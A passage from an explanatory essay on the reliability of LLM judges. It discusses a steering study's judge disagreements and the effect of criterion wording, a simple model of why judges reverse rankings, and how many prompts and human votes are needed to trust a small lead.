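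In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) changed the judge while still scoring each criterion separately. They studied activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal state while it writes, so that its answers emphasise a particular value. They used questions about climate change and four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics towards future generations.

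Steering towards one value often strengthens others as well. Pan and colleagues call this spillover and propose a mathematical correction that removes the overlap between the directions. To test it, they had a judge compare each steered answer with an unsteered one and say which put more emphasis on a single named value. The net steering effect is

$$\text{net effect} = \text{win rate on the target value} - \text{average win rate on the other values}$$

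If steering towards social justice wins 60% of comparisons on social justice and 45% on the other three values, the net effect is 15 points. A method that made answers more opinionated about everything would have a net effect close to zero.

Pan and colleagues tested four ways of finding the directions, each with and without the correction, and a ninth method that steers each value at a different layer of the model. DeepSeek and GPT-4o judged the same 50 questions:

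| Source of the directions | DeepSeek: uncorrected, corrected | GPT-4o: uncorrected, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.0, 15.3 | 3.8, 15.4 |
| ActAdd | −1.7, 4.0 | 3.7, 5.8 |
| RepE | 5.3, 6.8 | 5.4, 7.9 |
| Probe | 1.5, 3.8 | 8.1, 5.6 |

The main result held under both judges, with corrected contrast steering more than seven points ahead of any other method. The correction also helped ActAdd and RepE under both judges, and it improved contrast steering under two further judges, GPT-5-mini and a small Llama model.

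The two main judges agree mainly on the largest effect, although Pan and colleagues write that they "agree closely at the method level". In the published scores for all nine methods, the judges put 10 of the 36 pairs in opposite order, with a tau of about 0.42. Uncorrected probe steering ranked eighth under DeepSeek but second under GPT-4o, which reversed the effect of the correction on that method. On single verdicts, the judges had a kappa of only 0.39. This level of agreement was enough to identify one method with a large lead but not to rank methods a few points apart.

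The wording of the criterion could also pick the winner. In another test, DeepSeek compared corrected and uncorrected contrast answers directly on 50 items and decided which put more emphasis on the target value. Pan and colleagues asked the question in three ways:

| Question to the judge | Corrected answer preferred |
|---|---|
| Which response places more emphasis on the value? | 40% |
| Which response expresses the value more strongly? | 48% |
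| Which answer prioritises the value more? | 66% |

The two methods were nearly equal on target emphasis because the correction works mainly by reducing spillover. Pan and colleagues also chose the items to give neither method a clear advantage, so the percentages don't show which method is better. They do show that the result of a close comparison can still change when the judge is asked about a single criterion, even if the judge model stays the same.

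This is useful evidence about per-criterion scoring, but it has limited relevance to training methods. Pan and colleagues changed a model's behaviour without training it, and emphasis on social justice is quite different from honesty or harmlessness. They also didn't ask the same judges for overall verdicts, so we can't tell from their results which kind of scoring is more stable when the judge changes.

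### When a reversal is likely

A simple model brings these cases together. Suppose method X truly leads method Y by $d_k$ points on criterion $k$, where a negative number means that X trails. If judge $j$ gives the criterion a weight of $w_{jk}$, the lead it reports for X is

$$g_j = \sum_k w_{jk}d_k + b_j$$

The last term, $b_j$, is the judge's bias towards X minus its bias towards Y. It covers anything that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as formatting or a shared model family. Two judges name different winners when one has a positive $g_j$ and the other a negative one.

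The third section's models S and M show how this can happen. S leads M by 0.8 points on helpfulness, trails by 1.4 on harmlessness and ties on honesty. Three judges who agree on all these facts can still reach different verdicts:

| Judge | Weights for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty | Lead of S on the criteria | Extra bias towards S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | S |
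| Q | Equal | −0.2 | 0 | M |
| R | Equal | −0.2 | +0.3 | S |

P and Q disagree because they weigh the criteria differently. Q and R disagree because R favors something about S's style. If R favored both models' styles equally, the bias would cancel out and R would agree with Q. A well-known bias, such as a preference for long answers, can therefore decide one comparison without affecting the result of another.

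If S led on all three criteria, no set of weights could put M ahead, and only bias or chance could reverse the result.

*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example of judges with different priorities. Response A to a coding question is correct but terse, and response B is polished but contains a subtle, fatal bug. A judge with coding expertise prefers A 62% of the time, while two general-purpose judges each prefer A only 15% of the time. If all three judges give the same number of verdicts, A wins 31% of them overall.

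More verdicts from these judges would make B's win look more certain. For a team that needs working code, the expert's minority view is the right one. Yu and colleagues propose a statistical model that separately estimates the panel's shared ranking and each judge's systematic departures from it. The model makes the disagreement visible, but the team still has to decide whose view fits its purpose.

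Chance matters when the true gap is small. The next table shows how often a judge would name the wrong winner if X should win slightly more than half of comparisons. It assumes that verdicts are independent, that there are no ties, and that a biased judge lowers X's win rate by 3 points.

| X's true win rate | Judge's bias against X | Wrong winner with 500 prompts | Wrong winner with 10,000 prompts |
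|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | None | 33% | 2% |
| 55% | None | 1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 51% | 3 points | 81% | More than 99.9% |
| 55% | 3 points | 19% | Less than 0.1% |

Adding more prompts corrects the error when the bias is smaller than the true lead, but makes the wrong answer almost certain when the bias is larger. This fits Han and Kim's finding that extra verdicts didn't correct the poorly aligned judges.

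Per-criterion scoring removes one of the three causes if a team states its weights in advance, because a new judge can't change them. But the judge can still be biased on each criterion, and a lead of one or two points can still be due to chance. Yorke's accuracy-first instructions partly fix the weights inside an overall verdict. They barely changed the score for GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, perhaps because neither model was consistently more accurate than the other.

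All three causes could affect the imagined team with two fine-tuned copies of one model. The copies may be close in quality and differ mainly in their trade-offs, and the judge may come from the model family that supplied the ratings. A one- or two-point lead from a single overall judge would then be weak evidence that the leading copy is better.

Human votes can test whether a judge is picking the right winner, but the number needed depends heavily on the size of the gap in people's preferences. If people prefer one copy 60% of the time, about 65 independent votes give a 95% chance that the majority will favour it. Han and Kim similarly found that 25 to 100 votes were enough for gaps of at least this size. If that share is only 52%, the team would need about 1,700 votes for the same chance.
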